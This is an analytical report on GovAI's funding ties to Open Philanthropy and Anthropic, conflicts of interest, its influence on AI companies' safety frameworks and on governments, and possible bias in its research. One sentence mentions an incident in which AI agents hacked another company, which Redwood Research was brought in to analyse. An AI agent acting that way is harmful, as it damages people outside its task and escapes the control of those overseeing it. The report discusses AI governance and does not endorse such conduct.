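The evidence is mixed on whether the investment in Anthropic influenced the grants. Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, and it made its first recorded award to GovAI in May 2020, a year before the funding round. The investment therefore can't explain why Open Philanthropy began funding GovAI, but it could help explain why the funding grew, because all but $450,000 of the $15.8 million in known awards came later.

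The grants are also small compared with the stake. If Bass's valuation is right, a rise of about 0.2% in the shares' value would cover everything Open Philanthropy is known to have given GovAI. That doesn't show that any donor funded GovAI to protect the shares, but we can't dismiss the theory on the grounds that it would have been a waste of money.

Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, a group that campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Transformer reported that she has accused Coefficient Giving of declining to fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". A funder protecting its investment might well turn PauseAI US down, but so might a funder that thinks protests don't work. Elmore's accusation would be stronger if Coefficient Giving had also refused to fund quieter work that threatened Anthropic's profits.

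Coefficient Giving funds some work that could constrain AI companies. In November 2025, it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI later brought in to analyse an incident in which AI agents hacked another company (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). This is only modest evidence of the funder's independence, because OpenAI wanted Redwood's help.

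In 2025, GovAI's researchers worked on outside checks of safety frameworks and raised concerns about policies that let a company weaken its safeguards because a competitor has released a risky model. Both projects could create difficulties for Anthropic. GovAI received money from Coefficient Giving that year, but it was mostly for general support, so the funder may not have chosen either project.

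The last step, that the grants influence GovAI's conclusions, has the least evidence. No public email, draft or account by a former employee shows GovAI changing a finding to protect a funder's investment. Outsiders would struggle to get such evidence, so its absence is only mildly reassuring.

Suppose a donor does own shares, and each of the other three steps has an even chance of holding if the steps before it hold. The chance that all three hold is then one in eight. The numbers are only an illustration, but this is why proving that a donor owns shares falls far short of proving that a paper is biased.

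The calculation leaves out shared beliefs, which can influence research even if no donor owns stock. Karnofsky, for example, argued in 2026 for ways to help companies do more to reduce risk without slowing them down. A GovAI researcher might fully agree with that argument without knowing who owns Anthropic.

Shared beliefs don't guarantee loyalty to a company, however. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that several prominent people in AI safety openly broke with Anthropic before it went public. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, said that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic was the company most likely "to get everyone killed".

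### Donations from Anthropic's founders and staff

Gifts from people at Anthropic could soon matter more than the 2021 investments. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, which were worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to Pollard (2026) in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Much of the money has yet to arrive because many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

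Anthropic and its leaders have already put some money into AI politics. The company gave $20 million to Public First Action, which backs candidates who support AI safety regulation. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to a political fund that supports AI safeguards, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

Neither of those gifts went to GovAI, which did not name anyone from Anthropic among its 2025 funders. Anthropic employees could still have made small gifts, because GovAI does not name people who give through donation websites.

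Larger gifts could come directly or through Coefficient Giving, which now invites other donors to contribute to its funds. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that donors other than Good Ventures gave more than $100 million on its advice in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025. It told Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million from other donors for global health and wellbeing in recent years, so little of this outside money seems to have gone to AI research, though that could change quickly. If the co-founders gave GovAI 0.1% of what they have promised, it would receive $112 million, enough to cover more than nine years of spending at its 2025 rate.

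Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that it was "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and that society wouldn't necessarily want AI companies to regulate themselves. Coefficient Giving's sources of money so far are consistent with his denial, but it would be less convincing if gifts from Anthropic's staff came to fund most of the organisation's work on AI.

Donors could leave GovAI dependent on Anthropic's success even if they never asked for anything. Writing about Coefficient Giving's grantees in general, TNW argued that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Anthropic's market value fell from about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading towards $1 trillion in little more than a week. A think tank expecting a gift of Anthropic shares would have seen the gift lose a large part of its value. Its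 staff would then have a reason to hope the share price recovered, and might hesitate to publish something that could lower it further.

Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares with shares of its own. If an employee gave shares to GovAI and the matching shares went there too, GovAI's current rule would let it keep the employee's gift but require it to refuse the company's.

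## Have the ties given GovAI more influence on policy and company practice?

GovAI's ties to AI companies have probably given it more chances to influence them, but there seems to be no public case of a company changing its policy because of GovAI's advice. GovAI has influenced governments mostly because officials wanted its expertise, rather than because of these ties.

The argument for close ties is that they let an adviser influence a company's safety framework before it is published. Companies draft these frameworks in private and may be reluctant to reverse themselves after publishing. An adviser who sees the draft can get a bad clause fixed with one email, while someone who first reads the clause on the company's website has to persuade the company to admit a mistake.

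However, we can credit the ties only with changes that would not have happened without them. Suppose GovAI sends a company 20 comments on a draft and the company adopts 12. If the company's own lawyers had already raised nine of those 12, GovAI was responsible for three. The ties made a difference only if the company would have ignored the same three comments from a group it had no ties to.

### Advice on safety frameworks

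At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. GovAI reported giving some of these companies feedback on their frameworks in 2024, and giving more feedback in 2025. It also said it was getting more requests for expert input, both from companies writing safety policies and from government bodies.

GovAI did not name the companies, describe its advice or say what they did with it. The requests show that companies find GovAI useful, or at least safe to ask. But a company can ask for comments and ignore them, and it may want them partly to tell regulators that it consulted outside experts.

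No AI company seems to have publicly credited GovAI with a specific change. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's framework, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had received private feedback on previews of the new version. He described some of the questions without naming the people who asked them.

It is also unclear whether companies came to GovAI because of its ties. Many of them had to write a framework for the first time, by a deadline, and GovAI's researchers were among the few people publishing on how to do it. A company with no ties to GovAI could have found their grading rubric online.

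### The November 2024 conference

GovAI and the UK AI Security Institute ran a conference on safety frameworks near San Francisco on 21 and 22 November 2024, three months before the companies' deadline. Participants presented 51 papers. The call for submissions in the institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks* (2024) invited companies to present draft frameworks for feedback. Outsiders therefore had a chance to criticise policies while the companies could still change them.

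Only some outsiders had that chance, because the conference was invitation-only. The UK government (2024) had promised a "transparent and collaborative approach", but a member of the public had to make repeated freedom of information requests to learn how the organisers chose the guests. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Response* (2024) explained that the event was mainly for the companies that had made the Seoul commitments. The organisers chose other guests for their record of high-quality work on the conference's topics, and looked for hands-on experience of doing the research or developing frameworks. Anyone else who wanted to come had to write to a GovAI email address.

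Those criteria are sensible for a technical workshop, but they favour insiders, since few people outside the companies have worked on a safety framework. Still, the guest list was fairly broad. The department named more than 40 organisations, including Open Philanthropy but also the AI Now Institute, which is critical of the industry, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body.

GovAI's ties to companies may have made the conference easier to organise, but it could probably have happened without them, because the companies had made promises to governments and a government body was inviting them to discuss those promises. GovAI reported that several areas of consensus emerged, but its report does not list them, so we can't check whether they appeared in the frameworks companies published afterwards.

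### From paper to policy

Another way to look for influence is to check whether companies have adopted ideas from GovAI papers. The closest example is Google DeepMind's safety framework, which Allan Dafoe traces to his team's work on dangerous capabilities. Two GovAI researchers helped write Shevlane and colleagues' paper on testing for these capabilities, but Google DeepMind led the paper and would probably have adopted a similar policy anyway. Dafoe may well have changed Google DeepMind, but he would have done so as an employee of the company.

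GovAI did more of the work on safety cases, which are reports in which a developer argues, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2024, GovAI researchers published a paper on how AI developers could write them. They also worked with the AI Security Institute on a template for one type of safety case, in which the developer argues that a model isn't good enough at hacking to make cyberattacks much more dangerous.

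Anthropic's framework has included something similar. The company used to promise that if a model could fully automate the work of a junior researcher, it would make an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund on GovAI's website. (Jonas Freund previously published as Jonas Schuett.) Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. It now recommends that all frontier developers make a "strong argument" for safety when their models reach certain thresholds, but does not commit to always doing so itself.

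There is too little evidence to credit GovAI with Anthropic's use of safety cases. They were already common in other safety-critical industries, and the AI Security Institute was working on them too, so Anthropic could have taken the idea from elsewhere. Anthropic also kept the idea but dropped the commitment, so any influence GovAI had fell short of what a think tank would want.

Williams and Freund's own suggestions are easier to trace because the dates are clear. They published their analysis within a few weeks of the February 2026 rewrite. Anthropic had revised the framework four more times by July, so it had several chances to adopt their ideas. The table compares three of their suggestions with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

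| Suggestion | Anthropic's position in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Set minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals | An executive oversees whether resources are sufficient, but the governance rules set no minimum |
| Require the board's approval before releasing models above a certain level of capability | The chief executive and the same executive decide, unless the case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose |
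| Do more to help outside review bodies develop, for example by committing to work with them | Anthropic is working towards regular outside reviews, but has to arrange one only in narrow circumstances |

Anthropic had not clearly adopted any of the three. The exception to the rule on board approval was already in the February version, and Karnofsky had written that an outside review of the company's first risk report was under way. One change might be evidence of GovAI's influence: the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, can now demand an outside review. Williams and Freund did not mention this power in their account of the February version, so Anthropic may have added it later. Even if it did, many other people were asking for more outside scrutiny.

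On another issue, Anthropic moved away from GovAI's advice. GovAI researchers had warned in 2025 against tying safeguards to competitors' releases. Anthropic's rewrite kept its existing safeguards but made any stronger future ones depend more on what competitors do.

These examples don't rule out private influence. GovAI may have talked a company out of something worse, but the published framework wouldn't show that, so outsiders can't give GovAI credit for it.

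GovAI's reporting standard for dangerous-capability tests could provide better evidence of influence, because anyone can compare a company's public reports with it. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed what a developer should disclose when it tests whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts, including some at frontier companies, so ties may have helped them find out what companies could realistically publish.

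A follow-up study, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025), has already made that comparison for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each report included some useful details that the other two left out. All three came out in spring 2025, before the standard, so they can serve as a baseline. If later reports filled the gaps, particularly with details that only this standard asks for, GovAI would have a good claim to having changed company practice.

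### Work with governments

GovAI's work with governments is easier to explain without company ties.

| Work | What it required | Were company ties necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Comments on draft American guidance | Expertise | No |
| Secondments to the British technology ministry, the AI Security Institute and the OECD | Staff whom the hosts wanted | No |
| Safety-case papers with the AI Security Institute | Expertise and a government partner | Probably not |
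| Survey on risk thresholds with the OECD | Research skills and access to experts | Probably not |
| Vice-chair for the EU code of practice | Expertise and selection for the role | No, though knowing how companies work would help |

Secondments could be the most powerful of these because a secondee may draft the advice that a minister reads. GovAI has not reported what its people worked on at the technology ministry. Its two secondees to the OECD supported the Strategic Foresight Unit, which studies long-term trends, and there is no obvious reason a contact at OpenAI would have helped them get those posts. Ties to companies could even be a disadvantage, since a ministry planning to regulate AI companies might hesitate to take staff from an institute that advises them.

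Contacts in government probably helped GovAI more than ties to AI companies did, although some people provide both. Jade Leung, for example, worked at GovAI and OpenAI before becoming the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer. If the institute is more willing to work with GovAI partly because she knows its staff, we could call that a government tie or a tie to a former OpenAI employee.

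GovAI didn't need contacts to advise the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* (2024), by Murray, Schuett and four colleagues, responded to the agency's draft guidance on managing the risks of generative AI. Because GovAI published the comments, anyone can compare them with the draft and final versions to see which suggestions the agency might have taken. A match wouldn't prove that GovAI caused a change, since other people commented too, but the comparison offers far more evidence than we have for any company's framework.

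### The EU code of practice

Markus Anderljung's role in the EU code of practice is the most important of GovAI's government roles and the hardest to judge. The code explains how companies that make the most capable general-purpose models can meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act, and Anderljung helped draft it as a vice-chair. He had already led a long paper on regulating such models and worked on secondment in the UK Cabinet Office, so he was a plausible choice even without GovAI's links to companies.

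Those links could still have helped him do the job well. Company staff could have explained to him during the drafting how their tests worked, but they would have had a reason to exaggerate the difficulties of any new rule. An experienced adviser to companies might be better at spotting the exaggerations, or might have heard them so often that they sounded reasonable.

In both years when Anderljung was a vice-chair, GovAI, where he was director of policy and research, was also giving companies feedback on their safety frameworks. He was helping to write rules for the industry while his institute advised some AI companies on the policies those rules would affect. This is a conflict of interest under the broad definition that public bodies often use, even though no company donated to GovAI.

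Such a conflict can be managed. Anderljung could have stayed out of the advice to companies, or GovAI could have told the European Commission which companies it was advising, and both may have happened. But GovAI describes the code and the company advice in the same chapter of its annual reports without explaining how it kept them apart, or what the Commission asked the vice-chairs to disclose.

### Influence from nearer and further away

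METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has a much clearer record of influencing company practice than GovAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea of safety frameworks to METR's own work in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, and 11 more companies followed. METR's work also involves closer contact with companies than most of GovAI's does, because METR needs a developer's cooperation to test a model before its release. METR's success gives some support to the view that close ties increase influence, though it may have succeeded mainly because it had a good idea early.

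The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, keeps a greater distance from AI companies and tries to influence them mostly through public pressure. It publishes an index that grades them on safety, and it organised the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause. The letter drew worldwide attention, but the companies did not pause. The institute still has a tie to the industry through Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder and Anthropic investor who signed the letter.

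The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five large developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but these still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits. The institute noted that the improvements came as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the EU. If the deadlines caused the improvements, neither the institute's public grades nor GovAI's private advice was the main cause.

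Outsiders can also examine frameworks closely without advising the companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed 12 of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A study like this can show that a promise is vague, but not whether staff ignore it in practice, which someone closer to the company might know.

The three organisations differ in size, age and purpose as well as in how close their ties are, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of ties. The comparison still suggests that ties matter more for shaping detailed technical practices than for getting politicians to act. If so, GovAI's ties are most valuable in its advice on safety frameworks, which is also the part of its work that outsiders know least about.

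### The cost of private advice

Suppose GovAI tells a company that its promise to delay a risky model is unrealistic, and the company follows GovAI's suggestion to promise to publish a report instead. That might be good advice, since a promise the company would break is worth little, but it might also be a favour to the company. The public would see only the new promise and wouldn't know that an independent think tank had suggested it.

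The problem gets worse when GovAI later comments on the framework in public. In their article, Williams and Freund link to GovAI's conflict-of-interest rules but don't say whether GovAI had advised Anthropic on the policy. If it had, readers should know that Williams and Freund were partly assessing their own institute's suggestions. If it hadn't, they could have said so in one sentence.

Under Anthropic's rules for outside reviews of its risk reports, neither the reviewing organisation nor the individual reviewers can have a financial interest in the company. The individual reviewers also can't have close personal relationships with its staff, such as a family tie or a shared home. These minimum rules don't mention past advice to the company, so an institute that had helped write the framework might still qualify, although Anthropic could treat that help as a conflict under its more general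 ban.

Karnofsky acknowledged that impartial reviewers may be hard to find. He wrote that many Anthropic employees socialize with people in AI safety and could become major donors to the nonprofits that might do the reviews. He wasn't writing about GovAI, but GovAI belongs to the same community. The ties that help an institute give a company useful advice may also keep it from judging the results credibly, and in the long run it might have more influence as a credible reviewer than as an adviser.

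Influence over safety frameworks matters more now that new laws mean they are no longer purely voluntary. Williams and Freund wrote that the companies' frameworks had served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. Both require large frontier developers to publish frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

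A suggestion that GovAI makes privately to one company could therefore spread much further than it used to. Other companies might copy the resulting clause, and legislators might then treat it as normal practice. This would be an easy way to improve safety across the industry if GovAI's advice is good, but overly lenient advice would become a legal standard in the same way.

GovAI planned to focus much of its 2026 risk-management work on how companies can comply with these laws, including research on how to audit frontier developers. It also hoped to improve its advice to companies on their frameworks. The two projects could help each other, because GovAI would learn which promises auditors can check. But if GovAI recommends a vague clause to a company and later advises auditors to accept such clauses, auditors who follow that advice will not flag the clause as a problem.

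## Does GovAI's published work lean towards the companies or the funders?

GovAI's published work leans towards the large-scale risks that its main funder cares about, but not clearly towards the AI companies. GovAI's researchers have proposed binding rules that would cost frontier developers money, and have recently criticised some of those developers by name. But two of their 2023 proposals could have helped established companies against rivals, and GovAI now describes its work in terms that industry would find more comfortable.

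### What sponsorship does in other fields

The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine, where researchers have run thousands of trials on similar questions and declared who paid for most of them. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, published a review in 2017 called *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*. It combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

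Sponsored studies were 27% more likely than others to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Cochrane's reviewers rated the evidence for the first figure as moderate quality and for the second as low quality. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most standard checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means hiding who is getting which treatment. But their conclusions matched their own results less often.

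GovAI's work might therefore lean towards the companies or the funders even if its methods are sound. We also have to ask why the researchers chose their questions, and whether their conclusions go further than their results support.

The size of the effect in medical research doesn't apply to GovAI. Drug companies pay for tests of whether their own products work, whereas GovAI reports no company donations and many of its papers are arguments rather than experiments. Medical research on authorship is more relevant, because GovAI does write papers with company employees. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 industry-sponsored trials. The results favoured the sponsor in 91% of the trials with a company employee among the authors and in 79% of those without one. The employees may not have caused this difference, since a company might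 assign its own staff to the trials it expects to go well.

Research on corporate donations to nonprofits is closer to GovAI's work. American agencies must publish most proposed rules and invite comments on them. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with gifts from the foundations of large companies. In the year after a gift, a nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on a rule that its donor had also commented on. Its comment also resembled the donor's more closely than at other times. When a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment.

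Bertrand and colleagues considered two explanations. Nonprofits may change their comments in return for money, or companies may give to nonprofits that already agree with them just as a rule comes up. The second would require very precise timing. It could still mislead regulators who don't know about the gift, because they may take the company's and the nonprofit's comments as independent confirmation.

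GovAI refuses company money, so no company can buy its comments with a donation. But a philanthropic funder such as Open Philanthropy can help GovAI grow because it already agrees with GovAI, and officials will then hear that view more often without anyone having changed their mind. GovAI names its main funders, so officials can at least take this into account.

The study's method may be more useful here than its result. GovAI has sent comments on AI policy to several American agencies. A researcher could compare them with the comments Google, OpenAI and Anthropic sent in reply to the same requests, and with those from institutes with fewer ties to the companies.

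*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) examined technology companies' money in universities, including in AI ethics. It covered computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 33 who had published on AI ethics and whose funding could be traced, 19 (58%) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. Counting past jobs and funding as students, 32 had some financial tie.

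Those figures are weaker evidence of bias than they seem. Another 16 ethics authors had unknown funding. The share with company grants was also 58% among AI professors in general, so the ethicists were funded much like their colleagues. Abdalla and Abdalla also did not test whether funded professors reached different conclusions from unfunded ones.

Their comparison with the tobacco industry is more useful for judging GovAI. Tobacco companies paid for a lot of good research, but steered it towards the basic science of cancer and away from the effects of smoking. Someone who checked each study separately would have found little wrong and missed the bias, which showed only in what the whole list left out.

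### What a lean would look like

It is easy to find bias in a body of work after reading it, so it helps to settle beforehand what would count.

If GovAI leaned towards frontier developers, it would probably prefer voluntary promises to law, favour rules that large companies can meet more easily than their rivals, and avoid criticising companies by name. If it leaned towards Open Philanthropy, it would probably publish far more work on extreme risks, such as engineered epidemics, than on harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination.

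These signs can conflict. A licensing requirement is a binding rule, but it may also protect the companies that can afford a licence. None of the signs proves a motive, because someone with no ties might also worry more about epidemics than about discrimination.

### Licences and the charge of capture

In GovAI's main paper on regulation, Anderljung and colleagues considered requiring licences to release frontier models and perhaps to develop them, so the paper doesn't show a preference for voluntary promises.

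They compared a release licence to the approval a drug company needs to sell a medicine. They thought a development licence might be useful too, because thieves could steal a dangerous model before its release, or its developer could use it internally without releasing it. They compared this second licence to the American rules for experimental aircraft and for laboratories that hold dangerous germs.

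The charge of capture applies to this proposal. Deborah Raji warned in Politico that licences could strengthen monopolies, though she did not name GovAI.

Anderljung and colleagues had already written that regulation can make incumbents more powerful and that governments should actively work against this. They suggested giving authorities the power to stop abuses of market dominance, bringing a wide range of interest groups into rulemaking and rotating staff within regulators. But they covered these safeguards in a few sentences and the safety standards in several pages. A government that adopted the detailed standards without the vaguer safeguards could have ended up with the system Raji feared.

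The charge is therefore a fair warning about what licences might do, but a weaker explanation of why GovAI's researchers considered them, because the idea was popular well beyond the industry. The paper cites an American poll from January 2022 in which 52% of people supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance. In another poll it cites, from the following year, 70% did.

Another objection is that the proposal came before there was enough evidence for it. The paper conceded that the models then in use did not seem to have the dangerous capabilities it warned about. It replied, in effect, that such capabilities can appear without warning, so a government that waits for proof may have no time left to set up a regulator. This is a good argument for starting early on safety standards and reporting requirements, which impose a fairly small burden if the danger never arrives.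 It is a weaker argument for licences, which are much more burdensome and which the paper itself reserved for the riskiest activities.

There is more evidence now, some of it from GovAI. Its researchers worked with outside forecasters on a 2025 study of AI and epidemics. GovAI says the study found that language models had already passed capability thresholds that experts had expected them to reach only after 2030.

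In December 2025, GovAI's Luca Righetti estimated the harm such capabilities could cause. He supposed that AI enabled an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a pathogen as complex as influenza, and also helped them plan an attack. The yearly chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic might then rise from 0.15% to 1%. He estimated that this increase would cause 12,000 additional expected deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Eleven reviewers gave similar middle estimates, but all were very uncertain.

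This answers part of the objection, but it would be more convincing if more of the evidence came from people who had not already proposed the rules. Righetti's estimate also depends on AI helping beginners that much, which is the hardest part to establish.

### The warning about open models

The other contested proposal was about open models, which anyone can download, study and modify. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued that some future models would be too dangerous to release this way, at least at first.

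This proposal fits a lean towards frontier developers better than anything else GovAI has published. Limits on open release would mainly have burdened companies such as Meta and Stability AI, which released their models openly, rather than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which kept their leading models closed. Seger and colleagues acknowledged that the closed companies were acting partly out of "competitive concerns".

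They argued that openness tends to help defenders in ordinary software, because many people can find and fix flaws, but they expected AI to be different. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model or train it to do new and dangerous things. Flaws in AI models are hard to fix, and nobody can make users install an improved version. A developer also can't take back an open model after discovering it is dangerous.

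Seger and colleagues also set out the opposing argument that closing models slows innovation, prevents outsiders from checking them and leaves a few companies in control. They answered that developers could get many of the benefits of open release in safer ways, such as giving researchers and auditors special access, releasing models in stages and letting the public have a say in important decisions.

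Anyone can examine an open model without asking permission, but the company chooses who gets special access unless a law says otherwise, so an auditor who criticises the company may not be invited back. The authors admitted that their alternatives had shortcomings, and wanted governments to use liability law, licences or fines to enforce safety measures where the stakes were high enough.

There is evidence against reading the report as a favour to companies that keep their models closed. It said that openness had brought large net benefits so far, and that existing models had arguably not reached the most dangerous level. None of its 22 authors listed a job at a frontier developer, although Emma Bluemke joined Anthropic a few months later.

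GovAI's researchers had the same worry about closed models, because a stolen model is as hard to recall as an open one. Anderljung and colleagues suggested requiring companies to protect their models from theft before they could get a development licence. This would have been a burden for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. An institute mainly trying to protect those two companies would have written more about Meta's releases than about their own security.

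In the same year, GovAI published a paper by Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek on how general-purpose AI models could concentrate markets. An institute trying to shield the largest companies from scrutiny would be unlikely to choose that topic.

### GovAI's criticism of companies

Frontier developers had reason to dislike several of GovAI's more recent projects. For example, in 2025 Sophie Williams and four colleagues warned about tying safeguards to competitors' releases.

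In an invented example, a company called Birch releases a model with weak safeguards, and another, Alder, then relaxes its own because the danger already exists. A third company can now cite both to justify doing the same. One careless release has lowered the standard for everyone, even though each later company can say it added little to the risk.

GovAI's director co-wrote another 2025 paper, on outside checks of safety frameworks. Markus Anderljung also contributed to *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper on how outsiders should report flaws in AI systems. Outside review threatens any company whose practice falls short of its promises, though how much depends on who picks the reviewers and whether the public sees their findings.

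GovAI has also continued to propose binding rules. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) lists duties that governments could place on frontier developers, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and taking certain security measures. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, proposed a British regulator to oversee the most advanced AI development. The government elected in 2024 had promised to address the lack of law in this area but had not yet done so.

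Such a regulator would presumably oversee Google DeepMind, which is based in London and employs GovAI's founder. If GovAI wanted to please the company, it could have praised Britain's light regulation and advised the government to wait.

The regulator Ritchie and colleagues had in mind would be flexible and based on principles, which usually means it sets broad goals and lets companies decide how to meet them. This suits a technology that changes every few months, but it also suits companies with large legal teams, because they can argue at length about what a principle requires. A regulator without enough experts would often lose those arguments.

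GovAI was reluctant to criticise companies by name in its early years but is less so now. Williams and Jonas Freund published suggestions for improving Anthropic's safety framework, and the follow-up to GovAI's reporting standard identified gaps in reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Righetti wrote the harshest example, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, in a personal capacity in late 2024, while he worked for Open Philanthropy. The article criticises OpenAI's tests of whether its o1-preview model could help people make biological and other weapons. It could easily be mistaken for GovAI's work because Righetti joined GovAI in early 2025 and started its threat modelling team.

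OpenAI had concluded that o1-preview could help experts plan an attack but could not give beginners the hands-on laboratory skills they would need. If it had found that the model could give beginners those skills, its policy would have prevented it from releasing the model without further safeguards. OpenAI relied on three multiple-choice tests, and Righetti compared the model's scores on them with those of human experts.

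| What the test covered | o1-preview | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in laboratory instructions | 81% | About 79%, with internet access |
| Unwritten knowledge about making pathogens | 69%, for a near-final version | OpenAI gave no figure |
| Planning how to copy and join pieces of DNA | 39%, for a near-final version | 60% |

The tests could have supported OpenAI's conclusion if the model had clearly failed them. But it did about as well as experts on the first, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had failed the second, and it fell short on the third without access to the specialist software that experts use. Righetti concluded that he couldn't tell whether the model was high-risk, and he wasn't sure OpenAI could either. He also praised OpenAI for publishing enough to let him check, and said other companies published much less.

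Righetti wrote this article before he joined GovAI, so it isn't evidence that GovAI was willing to criticise OpenAI. But GovAI hired him within months, which an institute afraid of offending OpenAI might not have done. His later work there included the reporting standard, under which companies would provide the kind of detail he had found missing.

The article also shows that an Open Philanthropy employee felt free to criticise a frontier developer in public. It is weaker evidence of how Open Philanthropy would react to similar criticism of Anthropic, because Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested in Anthropic and fallen out with OpenAI.

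Someone who wants companies to stop building more powerful AI could reasonably find nearly all of GovAI's work too mild, because most of it is about how development can continue more safely. One exception is a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Freund, which proposed a scheme for developers to coordinate pauses based on test results. Even that scheme would only pause development when something goes wrong, rather than end it.

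### Extreme risks and present harms

GovAI's published work shows much more evidence of a lean towards the funder's priorities than towards the companies'. None of the 65 titles on GovAI's lists of papers for January 2023 to March 2024 and for 2025 mentions bias, discrimination or copyright. Many are about frontier models, computing power or dangerous capabilities.

Titles are a crude measure because a paper can cover topics that its title leaves out. Ritchie and colleagues called for updated laws on copyright and discrimination as well as a regulator for advanced AI. Seger and colleagues briefly listed hate speech, privacy violations and poor working conditions for people who label data before turning to extreme risks, their main concern. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems, and presented their own proposal as an addition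 to that work.

GovAI's researchers mostly leave the study of AI's present harms to others, though they don't dismiss those harms. Their focus matches the preferences of Open Philanthropy, which categorizes its grants to GovAI under "potential risks from advanced AI."

GovAI began in 2016 on the premise that AI would transform the world, four years before its first recorded award from Open Philanthropy. The funder probably chose GovAI because of this focus, rather than creating it, and then helped GovAI pursue it on a much larger scale. This resembles the more innocent explanation in Bertrand and colleagues' study, and it has a similar effect on policy. A minister who hears from ten experts on epidemics and one on discrimination may conclude that epidemics are the more serious problem, when the difference in numbers partly reflects what donors wanted to fund.

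### The change of wording

GovAI has changed how it describes its purpose. In its report for 2023, GovAI said its mission was to "positively shape AI's lasting impact on the world". At the end of the report, it promised to do everything in its power to ensure that AI is developed safely.

In GovAI's report for 2025, its director, Ben Garfinkel, asked how decision-makers could make sure that valuable AI systems are "developed quickly and adopted widely", and then how they could protect the public from harm. By November 2026, the questions on GovAI's website included how companies could manage risks "without hindering innovation and adoption", and which existing regulations might need to be amended or removed because of AI.

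The new wording is friendlier to industry, but some of the ideas behind it are older. In a 2023 paper about regulation, Anderljung and colleagues warned that badly designed rules could hold back innovation, including research on making AI safer. GovAI now includes this warning when it introduces itself.

GovAI also says it has expanded its work on labour markets and American competitiveness.

| | Total | On economics, labour or competitiveness |
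|---|---|---|
| Papers, January 2023 to March 2024 | 37 | 5 (14%) |
| Papers, 2025 | 28 | 4 (14%) |
| Shorter pieces, January 2023 to March 2024 | 22 | 2 (9%) |
| Shorter pieces, 2025 | 8 | 5 (63%) |

The share of full papers on these subjects has barely changed, though sorting papers by title involves some judgement. The growth is in articles and briefings, and Sam Manning wrote or co-wrote all five of those from 2025. Korinek, an economist, wrote or co-wrote all five of the earlier papers. The apparent change of direction at GovAI is therefore partly the result of hiring one productive researcher.

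This work isn't always good for companies either. One of Manning's articles was about how to share the wealth that AI creates. Amelia Michael's study of data centres found that building them in the United Arab Emirates would cost about as much as building them in the United States. She suggested that American companies might be interested in the Emirates for other reasons, such as subsidies. Her finding is unhelpful to any company that wants to tell Washington it is building there to save money.

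The study of companies' exposure to language models, which had two OpenAI employees among its authors, is a more plausible example of the kind of bias that Cochrane found. It measured how many tasks the models could affect, but a tool can affect a task without making anyone more productive, so the study's suggestion of significant productivity gains goes further than its measurements. GovAI's trial of AI tools for legal work, by contrast, measured productivity directly.

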